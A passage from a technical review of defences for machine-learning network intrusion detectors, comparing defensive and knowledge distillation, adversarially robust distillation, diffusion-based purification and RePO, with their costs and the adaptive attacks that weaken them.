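Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted defensive distillation to network flows and to random forests, which have no softmax or temperature. They trained a first forest on the true labels and counted its votes for each flow. If 69 of 100 trees classified a flow as malicious, its new label was 0.69. They then trained a second forest to predict these new labels, and the detector rounded its output to 0 or 1.

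They used CTU-13, a dataset of over 20 million flows that includes real botnet traffic, and built a separate detector for each of six botnet families. To imitate an attacker, they increased one to four features of the malicious flows by fixed amounts, ranging from 1 second, 1 byte or 1 packet to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes or 100 packets. They then recalculated the features that depend on these, such as bytes per second. The 15 combinations of features, nine sizes of increase and six families produced 810 altered datasets.

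The distilled detector did clearly better on 759 of these datasets and about equally well on the other 51. Its average detection rate was between 46% and 61%, depending on the size of the change, compared with 11% to 45% for an ordinary forest. On unaltered traffic, it caught 97.5% of malicious flows, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary forest, and a slightly larger share of its alarms were real. For one family, NSIS.ay, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 2.2% of all alarms. Average training time rose from 32 to 87 seconds because distillation requires training two forests, and the second kind takes longer.

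The attack used no gradients, so hiding them cannot explain this gain. It is unclear whether the softened labels explain it either. The first forest labelled its own training data, and nearly all of a forest's trees usually agree on flows it has already seen, so many of the new labels were probably close to 0 or 1. The gain could also come from other differences in the second forest, which predicts numbers instead of classes, has 1,352 trees and considers half the features at each split. The researchers could have separated these effects from that of the softened labels by training the same kind of forest on the original labels.

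This attack was not adaptive either, because the changes were the same for every detector and the attacker got no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues dismiss Carlini and Wagner's attack as unrealistic because an attacker with complete control of a detector could do more damage in other ways. This objection is reasonable for white-box attacks but does not apply to attacks transferred from another model. An attacker who can observe which connections get through could also try several of the 135 alterations for each family and keep the ones that work.

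### A 2025 test on mobile networks

Gajjar et al. (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested distillation and adversarial training on software that helps manage mobile networks. They chose defences that do not slow the model in use. Their attacker trained a substitute model and transferred adversarial examples from it. The attack overcame distillation on an app that classifies images of radio signals, but adversarial training gave better protection.

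The attack did not need to target distillation specifically because it never used the defended model's gradients. The comparison gives adversarial training an advantage because Gajjar et al. created its training examples with the same substitute model that the attacker used. The app is also not an intrusion detector, so the result is weak evidence of how much either defence would help one.

### What defensive distillation costs

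Defensive distillation requires little extra computation. Training takes about twice as long as usual, plus one pass through the data to compute the new labels. For 20 epochs, this is about 40 units of computation per flow, compared with 220 for ten-step PGD training. For detectors as small as those of elShehaby and Matrawy, the extra time would be well under a minute. Distillation doesn't change the detector's size or speed, but each later update also requires two training runs.

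Distillation can also make the alarm threshold harder to set. Judging from the published figures, the network's average confidence in its correct answers on CIFAR-10 at T = 20 was about 99.6%. If a detector gives thousands of flows a score of exactly 1, an operator cannot reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, because the weakest alarms have the same score as the strongest. The operator could avoid this by setting the threshold on the difference between the logits.

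The largest cost is a false sense of safety. Suppose a network receives 80 evasive flows a day. An operator who trusted the 0.45% attack success rate originally reported on MNIST would expect to miss about one every three days. Against an attack like Carlini and Wagner's first one, which succeeded 96% of the time, the detector would miss about 77 a day. These rates come from images and would differ for traffic, but they show how wrong the operator's estimate could be. An operator who believes the detector is safe may also decide against adversarial training or stop looking for missed attacks.

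Defensive distillation adds little computing cost (R in the break-even condition), but it also catches few extra evasive attacks (G). It is most likely to stop an attacker who has full access to the model and uses a standard gradient attack without adapting it, and there is little evidence that such attackers are common.

### Confusion with the other kind of distillation

Hinton and co-authors introduced knowledge distillation before Papernot and colleagues adapted it into defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues kept the softened labels and the temperature but made both networks the same size, because they wanted robustness instead of compression. Zhang and colleagues list Hinton's method as a defence under the name "network distillation".

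The mistake can make one method appear to have the benefits of both. A small student network that was also trained at a high temperature may seem to resist gradient attacks for the same misleading reason as a defensively distilled network.

Recent surveys differ in how they present the defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original figures, including the fall to under 0.5%, and Nasir and colleagues list the defence among those available for intrusion detectors. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that later research found critical weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that adaptive attacks defeat defensive distillation, but suggests that it could still be useful against black-box noise. The success of the transferred attacks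 described above is a reason to doubt that advice, because they are black-box attacks.

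## Knowledge distillation into smaller detectors

Unlike defensive distillation, knowledge distillation aims to reduce the computing resources a detector needs, and any robustness the small student network gains from its larger teacher is a by-product. An operator might distil a detector to fit it onto a home router or factory sensor that is too small for the teacher. In image experiments, students have gained some robustness from robust teachers. To get this reliably, the defender also has to attack the student during training, which takes as much computation as adversarial training.

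### The student's loss

The student learns from the true labels and from the teacher's softened outputs. Benaddi, Jouhari and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection in IoT via SHAP-Guided Feature Pruning*, use the standard loss:

student loss = (1 − α) · L(θ, x, y) + α · T² · KL(p ‖ q).

L is the ordinary loss on the true label. The teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q are both softened at temperature T. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero when they agree:

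KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The weight α sets how closely the student follows the teacher, and T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

Suppose T = 2, α = 0.7, and the softened probability that a malicious flow is "malicious" is 0.8 for the teacher and 0.6 for the student. The divergence is then 0.092. At a temperature of 1, the student's probability is 0.69, so L is 0.37. The total loss is 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7 × 4 × 0.092, or about 0.37, and more than two thirds of it comes from the disagreement with the teacher.

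A teacher that only separates benign from malicious traffic gives the student a single confidence score per flow. If the teacher distinguishes nine kinds of attack, its softened outputs also indicate which attacks resemble one another, so a multi-class detector can gain more from distillation.

### How much computing a student saves

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs needs n × m multiplications. The table compares two hypothetical detectors that take 42 features and return one score.

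| Detector | Hidden layers | Multiplications per flow | Size at 4 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 256, 512, 1024, 512, 256 | 1,321,728 | 5.3 MB |
| Student | 128, 64 | 13,632 | 55 KB |

The student needs about 97 times fewer multiplications than the teacher. This hardly matters on a server, because the teacher would need only about 150 million multiplications a second to check 10 million flows a day. But a device that can do 10 million multiplications a second could check about 7 flows a second with the teacher and over 700 with the student.

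The defender still has to train the teacher. If a training step takes about three times as much computing as a detection, training for 20 epochs on a million flows takes as much computing as 60 million detections, which is six days of the teacher's work at 10 million flows a day. Ten-step PGD training would raise that to 66 days. An operator who retrained such a teacher every month would use more computing on training than the student saved. Distillation may still be useful, because the small device cannot run the teacher at all and a server can do the training.

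The operator could also skip the teacher and train the small network directly on the labels. Distillation is worth doing only if it produces a better small network than direct training does.

### Distilled detectors for small devices

Benaddi and colleagues built a student for TON_IOT, a dataset of traffic from a test network of connected devices. They estimated how much each input contributed to the teacher's output and kept only the most useful inputs. They also built each of the student's weight matrices from two smaller ones. For example, two 8 × 8 matrices with a total of 128 weights can generate a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096.

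| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 769,922 | 3,042 |
| Size | 3,022 KB | 22 KB |
| Flows per second | 36,800 | 239,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.89% | 99.68% |

The student has about 250 times fewer parameters but is only 6.5 times faster, probably because fixed overheads take up much of the time in such a small network. Storing its weights in 8 bits made it slightly slower and saved no space. The researchers ran everything on Google Colab, a cloud service, so the speeds don't show how fast the student would run on a small device.

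Elsewhere the paper gives 998,274 parameters for the teacher and 1,282 for the student. The two teacher counts exactly match networks with 1,624 and 1,178 inputs, so the figures probably come from different versions of the experiment.

The accuracy loss of 0.21 points would produce many more false alarms on a busy network. The student missed no attacks, so all its errors were false alarms, at a rate of 0.34%. Its precision implies that about 6% of the test flows were malicious, so the teacher's false-alarm rate was at most about 0.12%. On a network with 10 million flows a day, the student would raise at least 22,000 more false alarms than the teacher. Benaddi and colleagues warn that the attacks in TON_IOT are easy to separate from benign traffic and that decision trees score about as well.

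In *Unlearning to Protect*, Hasan and Alam (2026) used distillation to train a botnet detector that needs 2,370 arithmetic operations per decision and reached 99.60% accuracy. Only 7,570 of the 15 million flows they used from the BoT-IoT dataset were benign, so a detector that raised an alarm for every flow would score 99.95%. The distilled detector made about 12,000 errors on the 3 million test flows, which included about 1,500 benign flows if the proportions were the same. In that case, its accuracy is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%.

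Neither result shows how much the teacher helped. Hasan and Alam list accuracy with and without a teacher for DistillMal, a malware detector by Miao and co-authors. Distillation raised the accuracy of a small text network by 0.7 points, from 88.4% to 89.1%, and the teacher reached 89.2%.

There is little evidence on how distilled detectors perform under attack. Benaddi and colleagues measured size, speed and clean accuracy but did not attack their detector. Hasan and Alam write that distillation makes security models more robust, but they cite earlier work for this claim, and their main results cover only clean performance and computing requirements. A fair test would also need a small network trained without a teacher for comparison, because elShehaby and Matrawy found that shallower networks resisted gradient attacks better on average even without distillation.

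### Robustness from the teacher alone

Most experiments on whether robustness passes from teacher to student use images. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues trained a student on CIFAR-10 using MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and attacked it with 20-step PGD. With an ordinary teacher, the student's robust accuracy was 0%. With an adversarially trained teacher that had 44.5% robust accuracy, the student reached 38.2%, despite training only on unaltered images.

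A student does not reliably inherit its teacher's robustness. A larger teacher with 56.6% robust accuracy produced a student with only 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%.

The student's robust accuracy also fell quickly as the true labels gained weight in its loss. It was 38.2% with α = 1, which removes the label term, and 28.4% with α = 0.99. With α = 0.95, it fell to 9.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6%. Benaddi and colleagues tried values of α from 0.5 to 0.9, and the image students had at most 8% robust accuracy when α was 0.9 or lower. If traffic behaves like images in this respect, a detector distilled with such settings would lose most of a robust teacher's protection.

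### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues therefore added an attack to the student's training:

1. Train a large teacher adversarially and store its softened outputs for the unaltered training data.
2. For each batch, run K steps of PGD against the current student to find a harmful change δ for each input.
3. Update the student so that its output on the altered input x + δ moves closer to the teacher's stored output on x.

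The loss is

α · T² · KL( p(x) ‖ q(x + δ) ) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x, y).

The first term resembles the TRADES penalty, except that the student has to match the teacher's output on the original input instead of the student's own output on that input. The next table gives clean and robust accuracy for the MobileNetV2 students. "Robust" distillation means the procedure above.

| Teacher | Teacher, clean / robust | Student's training | Student, clean / robust |
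|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Adversarial training | 80.5% / 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.8% / 0.0% | Plain distillation | 93.5% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.8% / 0.0% | Robust distillation | 84.2% / 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.5% / 44.5% | Plain distillation | 76.9% / 38.2% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.5% / 44.5% | Robust distillation | 79.5% / 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet | 84.9% / 56.6% | Plain distillation | 85.6% / 21.7% |
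| Robust WideResNet | 84.9% / 56.6% | Robust distillation | 82.6% / 50.4% |

Most of the robustness comes from the attack in step 2. A student trained with a non-robust teacher still reached 44.6% robust accuracy, and replacing that teacher with a robust ResNet-18 added less than six points. The best student beat ordinary adversarial training by 3.5 points in robust accuracy and about two points in clean accuracy.

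The attack also accounts for most of the student's training time. Plain distillation took 5.1 hours, while robust distillation and adversarial training each took 41.1. These times exclude training the teacher, and the WideResNet needs about 70 times as much computing per image as the student. Training both invented detectors robustly for the same number of epochs would take about 98 times as much computing as adversarially training the student alone. A faster version based on "free" training took 5.2 hours, but its robust accuracy was only 37.1%.

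A defender can reuse the teacher for several students, but each student normally needs its own robust distillation. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) instead train one large network from which engineers can extract smaller ones for different devices. They claim a 60-fold reduction in computing, although the figure depends on how many students the defender would otherwise train. The saving would matter little for a student with 14,000 weights, since the teacher accounts for most of the computing.

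Later comparisons find small gains or none. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Robust distillation reached 45.8% accuracy, slightly below adversarial training's 46.6%, although it had done better than adversarial training under PGD. Their own variant reached 47.8%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, used a teacher with 84.8% clean accuracy and 54.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A MobileNetV2 student reached 80.0% clean accuracy and 45.1% under AutoAttack with PGD training, 81.8% and 48.7% with Goldblum and colleagues' 2019 method, and 82.2% and 50.9% with the 2026 paper's method. For a ResNet-18 student, however, Goldblum and colleagues' method reached 50.0% under AutoAttack, the same as training the student directly with the method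 used for the teacher.

The newer method is more accurate but takes much more computation, because each attack step also needs gradients from the teacher. For the hypothetical detectors, each student update would take roughly 90 times as much computation as in ordinary ten-step adversarial training.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several public robust models into a ResNet-18. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of them. In the teachers' names, the first number is depth and the second is width. The last column gives the share of attacks computed on the student that also worked against the teacher.

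| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The weakest teacher produced the strongest student. The smallest teacher produced the worst student and a much larger one produced a good one, which contradicts researchers' earlier explanation that a difference in size between teacher and student causes poor results. The two teachers that produced poor students remained very confident on images altered to fool the student, while the two that produced good students became less confident. When Lee and Chung made a good teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in true labels, the student's results became less stable and it overfitted more.

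In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 robust models of each design and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. There were 8,979 such images out of 50,000 for MobileNetV2, but only 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

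The effect of such images follows from the gradient of the distillation loss. At a temperature of 1, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show, the gradient for each of the student's logits is

student's probability − teacher's probability.

Suppose a student gives a flow a 0.5 probability of being malicious and the teacher gives it 0.99. The student's probability minus the teacher's is −0.49, so every training pass pushes the student towards "malicious". Because the student lacks the features the teacher relies on, it can match the teacher only by memorising accidental details of that flow, which an attacker can then exploit in other flows. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the flow does not push the student to memorise anything.

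Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network and tested it with five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. The students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable images and 50.6% when it was uncertain. Their clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the uncertain teacher. Robust accuracy fell 7.2 points from its peak during training with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. A defender can therefore compare teachers before distillation by measuring how uncertain each one is on the training examples that a single adversarially trained reference model gets wrong.

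Zhang and colleagues' multi-class networks labelled nearly all infiltration flows as benign, so a small student might also be unable to learn to recognise them. If so, a large teacher that had memorised those flows would be a poor choice, however well it scored on its own.

### A second teacher and certified robustness

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher, trained only on unaltered images, to recover some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.3% to about 84.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 51.8%.

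The second teacher helped only larger students. When the student was much smaller than a quarter of the size of the 46-million-parameter teacher, the original single-teacher method was more robust. That method's robust accuracy fell from 51.8% for a student with 11 million parameters to 44.3% for one with 1 million. The invented student detector is about a hundredth of its teacher's size, so a second teacher might well make it less robust.

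Melis and colleagues use distillation to improve certified robustness, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a particular decision. Their method passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculates limits on the output. For the three-feature detector from the introduction, z = 0.3 and the weights' absolute values add up to 9, so a budget of 0.03 can lower z by at most 0.27, to 0.03. The detector would still raise an alarm under any attack within that budget.

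Their loss combines robust distillation with a penalty based on these limits. In their image experiments, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher when the student matched the teacher's outputs rather than its internal features. But the teacher and student have the same design, so the method does not reduce the computation needed for detection.

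## Reconstructing the input before or during detection

Adversarial training and distillation require extra computing before a detector is deployed. Input reconstruction adds most of its computing afterwards, because a neural network has to rebuild every flow. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) used reconstruction to raise a detector's accuracy on adversarial flows from 2% to 78%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic fell from 86% to 80%, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the reconstruction. Researchers who knew how similar image defences worked broke or badly weakened most of those they attacked.

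### Cleaning a flow or scoring it

A purifier P rebuilds each flow x and passes the result to an existing classifier f, which computes f(P(x)) instead of f(x). The classifier doesn't change, so an operator can turn purification on during an attack and off afterwards.

The anomaly detectors described in the introduction raise an alarm when the reconstruction error of their autoencoder F, ‖F(x) − x‖², exceeds a threshold, so they need no separate classifier.

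A purifier that changes its input too much can turn a malicious flow into a benign one. An autoencoder used for detection has the opposite problem. If it copies its input too well, it also reproduces malicious flows with low error, so it raises no alarm.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

A denoising autoencoder learns to repair damaged inputs. During training, the defender corrupts each input, for example by setting some features to zero, and penalises the difference between the output and the original:

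loss = ‖F(corrupted x) − x‖².

The network can't copy its input, so it has to learn how the features depend on one another. It rebuilds a flow in one pass.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers u into an artificial sample, and a second network that tries to distinguish these samples from real ones. Defense-GAN, an image purifier by Samangouei and co-authors, looks for the artificial sample closest to the input,

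u* = argmin_u ‖G(u) − x‖²,

and classifies G(u*) instead of x. This search takes many gradient steps for every input.

A diffusion model adds random noise to the data in small steps and trains a network to remove it. If βₜ is the variance of the noise added at step t, the flow after t steps is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n, with aₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ).

Here x₀ is the flow as it arrives and n is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The formula lets the defender jump straight to step t, but the way back takes one network pass per step. In the notation used here, the reverse step that Kang, Song and Li (2023) give in *DiffAttack* is

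xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − aₜ) · n_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · n′.

The network n_θ estimates the noise in xₜ, n′ is fresh noise, and σₜ sets its size.

A diffusion model generates new data from pure noise. A diffusion-based purifier instead adds just enough noise to an input to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) summarises a proof by Nie and co-authors, whose DiffPure is the best-known purifier of this kind. The proof shows that altered and unaltered inputs become steadily harder to tell apart as the noise grows, but it doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt input still belongs to its original class.

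### A diffusion purifier for network flows

Merzouk and colleagues placed a diffusion model in front of a classifier with five hidden layers of 256, 512, 1,024, 512 and 256 units. The diffusion network had ten hidden layers of 960 units. They trained the two networks on UNSW-NB15 and, in a separate experiment, on NSL-KDD.

On UNSW-NB15, FGSM with ε = 0.03 lowered accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise for 44 steps and then removing it for 44 steps raised accuracy on the altered flows to 78%. The table gives the highest accuracy after purification for each of the five attacks and the number of steps that produced it. JSMA changes only a few influential features, and the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change in straight-line distance. The FGSM row comes from a set of ten runs in which the best number of steps was 46.

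| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | Steps | NSL-KDD | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 15 | 80.4% | 9 |
| JSMA | 80.2% | 23 | 79.8% | 19 |
| BIM | 78.2% | 46 | 78.4% | 44 |
| FGSM | 77.9% | 46 | 78.4% | 54 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 73.9% | 17 | 75.8% | 26 |

The purifier was trained without adversarial examples, so its success against five attacks is an advantage over adversarial training, which tends to work best against the attack used in training. However, the researchers picked the best number of steps for each attack after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one number in advance.

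The six-point loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic could add many false alarms, but Merzouk and colleagues report only accuracy, so the split between false alarms and missed attacks is unknown. About 45% of the UNSW-NB15 test records are benign, so if all the new errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would rise by 13 points. On a network with 10 million flows and 1,000 attacks a day, that would add about 1.3 million false alarms a day. If the errors were spread evenly over both classes, the same network would have 600,000 more false alarms and miss 60 more attacks a day.

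The attack was also unrealistic in a way that may have helped the purifier. In *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, a doctoral thesis that includes the purification study, Merzouk (2024) checked adversarial flows from an earlier experiment on the same dataset. Every flow altered with FGSM, BIM or DeepFool contained impossible values, such as 0.1 in a feature that can only be 0 or 1. A flow produced by another attack had a packet lifetime of 474, although the maximum is 255. A model that has learned what real flows look like may remove such values easily, but it would have less to correct in a flow that an attacker had kept valid.

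### How much noise to add

The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the information that the classifier needs, so the best amount depends on the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, ε. On UNSW-NB15, Merzouk found that the best number of steps rose from 39 at ε = 0.01 to 57 at ε = 0.05, while accuracy on the altered flows fell from 79.8% to 76.3%. The defender doesn't know ε and has to add noise to every flow, so preparing for a large perturbation lowers accuracy on unaltered flows.

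Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best total variance, 1 − aₜ, is close to ε. This is probably a coincidence. Variance is the square of the typical change to a feature, and after 44 steps that change is 0.15, five times ε. When ε rose fivefold, the best variance only doubled, from about 0.018 to 0.037.

They also tried several noise schedules with ε fixed at 0.03. Calculated from the published step counts, the best total variance ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.19, depending on the schedule. The highest accuracy, 81.0%, came from a schedule with a total variance of about 0.004, while the schedule with the least noise, about a tenth of that, reached only 73.2%. A defender therefore can't calculate the right amount of noise from ε, even if ε were known, and has to find it by experiment.

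### When cleaning hides an attack

A diffusion model rebuilds a noisy flow as the kind of traffic that most probably produced it. This probability depends partly on how common each kind was in the training data, so rare attacks are at risk of being rebuilt as more common traffic.

In an invented example, a feature is 0 in benign flows and 0.3 in flows from a rare attack, so a classifier can separate them perfectly. The purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one attack flow stays at 0.3. With this noise, an attack flow is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as a benign flow to have that value. But if only one training flow in 10,000 came from the attack, the odds that the flow is an attack are about 7.4 to 10,000, and an ideal diffusion model rebuilds it as benign more than 99.9% of the time. This hides the attack from the classifier, even though nobody had altered the flow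 to evade detection.

With equal numbers of benign and malicious flows in the training data, the model would rebuild this flow as malicious 88% of the time. More evidence also helps. If five independent features each differed by 0.3, the odds would favour the attack by about two to one, even if only one training flow in 10,000 were malicious.

Because 68% of the UNSW-NB15 training data is malicious, the study by Merzouk and colleagues would hardly reveal this problem. They also do not report results by attack type, so it is unclear whether the purifier erases rare attacks.

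Image experiments confirm that purification often fails to recover the original input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation. A slightly different picture of the same animal is good enough for a photograph, but a small change to a rare feature of a network flow may remove the only sign of an attack.

An operator could reduce the risk by classifying both the original and the cleaned flow and raising an alarm if either looks malicious. Purification could then never suppress an alarm raised on the original flow, but the operator would have to handle the false alarms from both versions.

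### RePO: random masks and reconstruction error

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used reconstruction error itself as the alarm score. They were concerned that a large autoencoder learns to copy malicious traffic as well as benign traffic. Their method, Reconstruction from Partial Observation (RePO), therefore hides about 75% of the input values at random and trains the network to reconstruct all of them:

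loss = average of ‖F(x ⊙ r) − x‖².

The mask r is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ denotes multiplying it by the input, feature by feature. The score of a new flow is the average squared difference between its original and reconstructed features.

A single mask can hide the features that matter and make a benign flow look abnormal. An improved version, RePO+, makes 100 copies of each input with different masks, divides their scores into five groups of 20, and adds up the lowest score from each group. This rule could also help an attacker, since a malicious flow needs only one low score in each group. On unaltered traffic, with false alarms at 1%, RePO+ raised average detection from 27.7% to 34.8% for the packet version and from 21.6% to 25.5% for the flow version.

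Hashemi and Keller trained RePO on the benign Monday traffic of CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on the other four days. The packet version judges each packet together with the 19 before it. They compared this version with Kitsune, an earlier detector that can use either a set of small autoencoders or a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture. They compared the flow version with a detector based on a GAN and with DAGMM, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian mixture. The table gives the average detection rate over 11 attack types.

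| Detector | Unaltered attacks, 1% false alarms | Altered attacks, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RePO+, packets | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| Kitsune with autoencoders, packets | 5.7% | – |
| Kitsune with Gaussian mixture, packets | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| RePO+, flows | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| GAN-based detector, flows | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| DAGMM, flows | 4.9% | 35.2% |

RePO+ did better than the systems it was compared with on both unaltered and altered attacks, so robustness does not always lower clean performance. The masks stop the network from relying on a few features, which could help with both kinds of attack. But the comparison did not include the same network trained without masks, so part of the gain may have other causes.

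The absolute figures are much less impressive. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the flow version misses three quarters of attacks on average. On the example network, with 1,000 malicious flows among 10 million, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 400 would be real. The tests with altered attacks allowed a 10% false-alarm rate. Hashemi and Keller chose this rate because the other detectors caught so few attacks at 1% that an attacker would have had little left to hide.

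### Running costs and a 1 Gbit/s link

Merzouk and colleagues do not report how long purification takes, but the sizes of their networks allow an estimate. With the 196 inputs they give for UNSW-NB15 after encoding, one pass through the diffusion network takes about 8.7 million multiplications, and the classifier takes 1.36 million. Purification with 44 passes needs about 380 million, or 280 times as many as the classifier. A small device that can do 10 million multiplications a second would need about 38 seconds to purify each flow.

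A diffusion network with 512 units per layer instead of 960 would need less than a third of the multiplications for each pass, but it may not work. In the UNSW-NB15 experiments, the smaller network's reconstruction error ended at 0.362, compared with 0.009 for the larger one.

Training the diffusion purifier also takes a lot of computation. It went through the data 200,000 times, and the classifier 10,000 times. Given their sizes, training the purifier took about 127 times as much computation as training the classifier. Ten-step PGD training of the classifier would have taken about 11 times as much as its ordinary training. Purification avoids retraining the classifier, but the purifier needs retraining on new data when traffic changes.

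RePO+ needs much less computation. Hashemi and Keller trained the flow version in 25 seconds and the packet version in 7.5 minutes on one graphics card. The flow version checked 17,550 flows a second, processing all 100 copies of each. The packet version handled 3,285 packets a second when it classified every packet, or 65,700 when it classified non-overlapping blocks of 20. Average detection at a 1% false alarm rate was 34.8% either way.

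A 1 Gbit/s link filled with 1,500-byte packets carries about 83,000 packets a second. One card running the packet version in blocks could handle about four fifths of that, while checking every packet would limit the card to roughly 39 Mbit/s. CIC-IDS2017 has about 20 packets per flow, so the same link would carry about 4,200 flows a second, well within the flow version's capacity.

Small packets are harder to keep up with. If every packet were the smallest that Ethernet allows, the link would carry about 1.49 million a second, and the packet version would need 23 cards. If every packet also started a new flow, as in some scans and floods, the flow version would need 85 cards. An attacker could try to overload the detector this way before sending the main attack. The published speed of the flow version also excludes feature extraction, because Hashemi and Keller used the features supplied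 with the dataset.

Judging from the sizes of its networks, RePO+ performed about 0.7 trillion multiplications a second. As a rough estimate, a card running the diffusion purifier at that rate could purify and classify somewhat under 2,000 flows a second. That is enough for 10 million flows a day, but less than half of what a full 1 Gbit/s link would need. The estimate may be too high, because the purifier's 44 passes have to run one after another, whereas the 100 copies in RePO+ can run in parallel.

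### Attacks on the purifier

Testing a purifier properly requires an attack that targets both the purifier and the classifier. An adaptive attacker needs a flow that is still misclassified after purification, and so needs gradients for the whole pipeline f(P(x)). If the purifier has no usable gradient, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs it normally but replaces it with a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged, when computing gradients. If the purifier is random, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over many runs.

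In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used BPDA to attack PixelDefend, a purifier that looks for the most probable image close to the input. The attack lowered PixelDefend's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN held up better because its search for a reconstruction is imperfect. Athalye and co-authors found handwritten digits that the generator could produce and that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect search would return these digits unchanged, and robust accuracy would be 0%. Defense-GAN's search altered them enough to spoil many of the attacks, so a second attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. Accurate reconstruction could fail in the same way on traffic if an attacker finds a realistic malicious flow that the detector misclassifies.

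*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that do extra computation on each input, seven of which purify images. The purifiers took between 4 and 518 times as long as the classifier alone. Three of them lowered the robust accuracy of an already robust classifier by 1 to 5.5 points, and a fourth made no difference. The other three were applied to classifiers with little or no robustness. One raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7% at 176 times the running time, although its designers had reported 69.7%. Another raised it by 3.7 points at 518 times the running time.

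Diffusion models were harder to attack because they run for so many steps. DiffPure uses hundreds, so gradients have to pass through thousands of layers, where they can vanish or take more memory to compute than is available. Kang and colleagues saved memory by storing the intermediate images and recomputing one step at a time. To get useful gradients, they also added a term to the attack's objective that pushes the rebuilt image away from the noisy one at several steps. On CIFAR-10, where DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.0%, its robust accuracy fell from 70.6% under its designers' own attack to 46.9% under this one.

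Later tests have lowered the estimate further. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 46.8% for an attack with full gradients and EOT, and 16.8% when the attacker also knows the random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced that stricter test, concludes that these purifiers work mainly because their randomness misleads the attacker, not because they remove the perturbation. An outside attacker normally can't know the random numbers, so 16.8% is too pessimistic a forecast, but it is good evidence about why the defence works.

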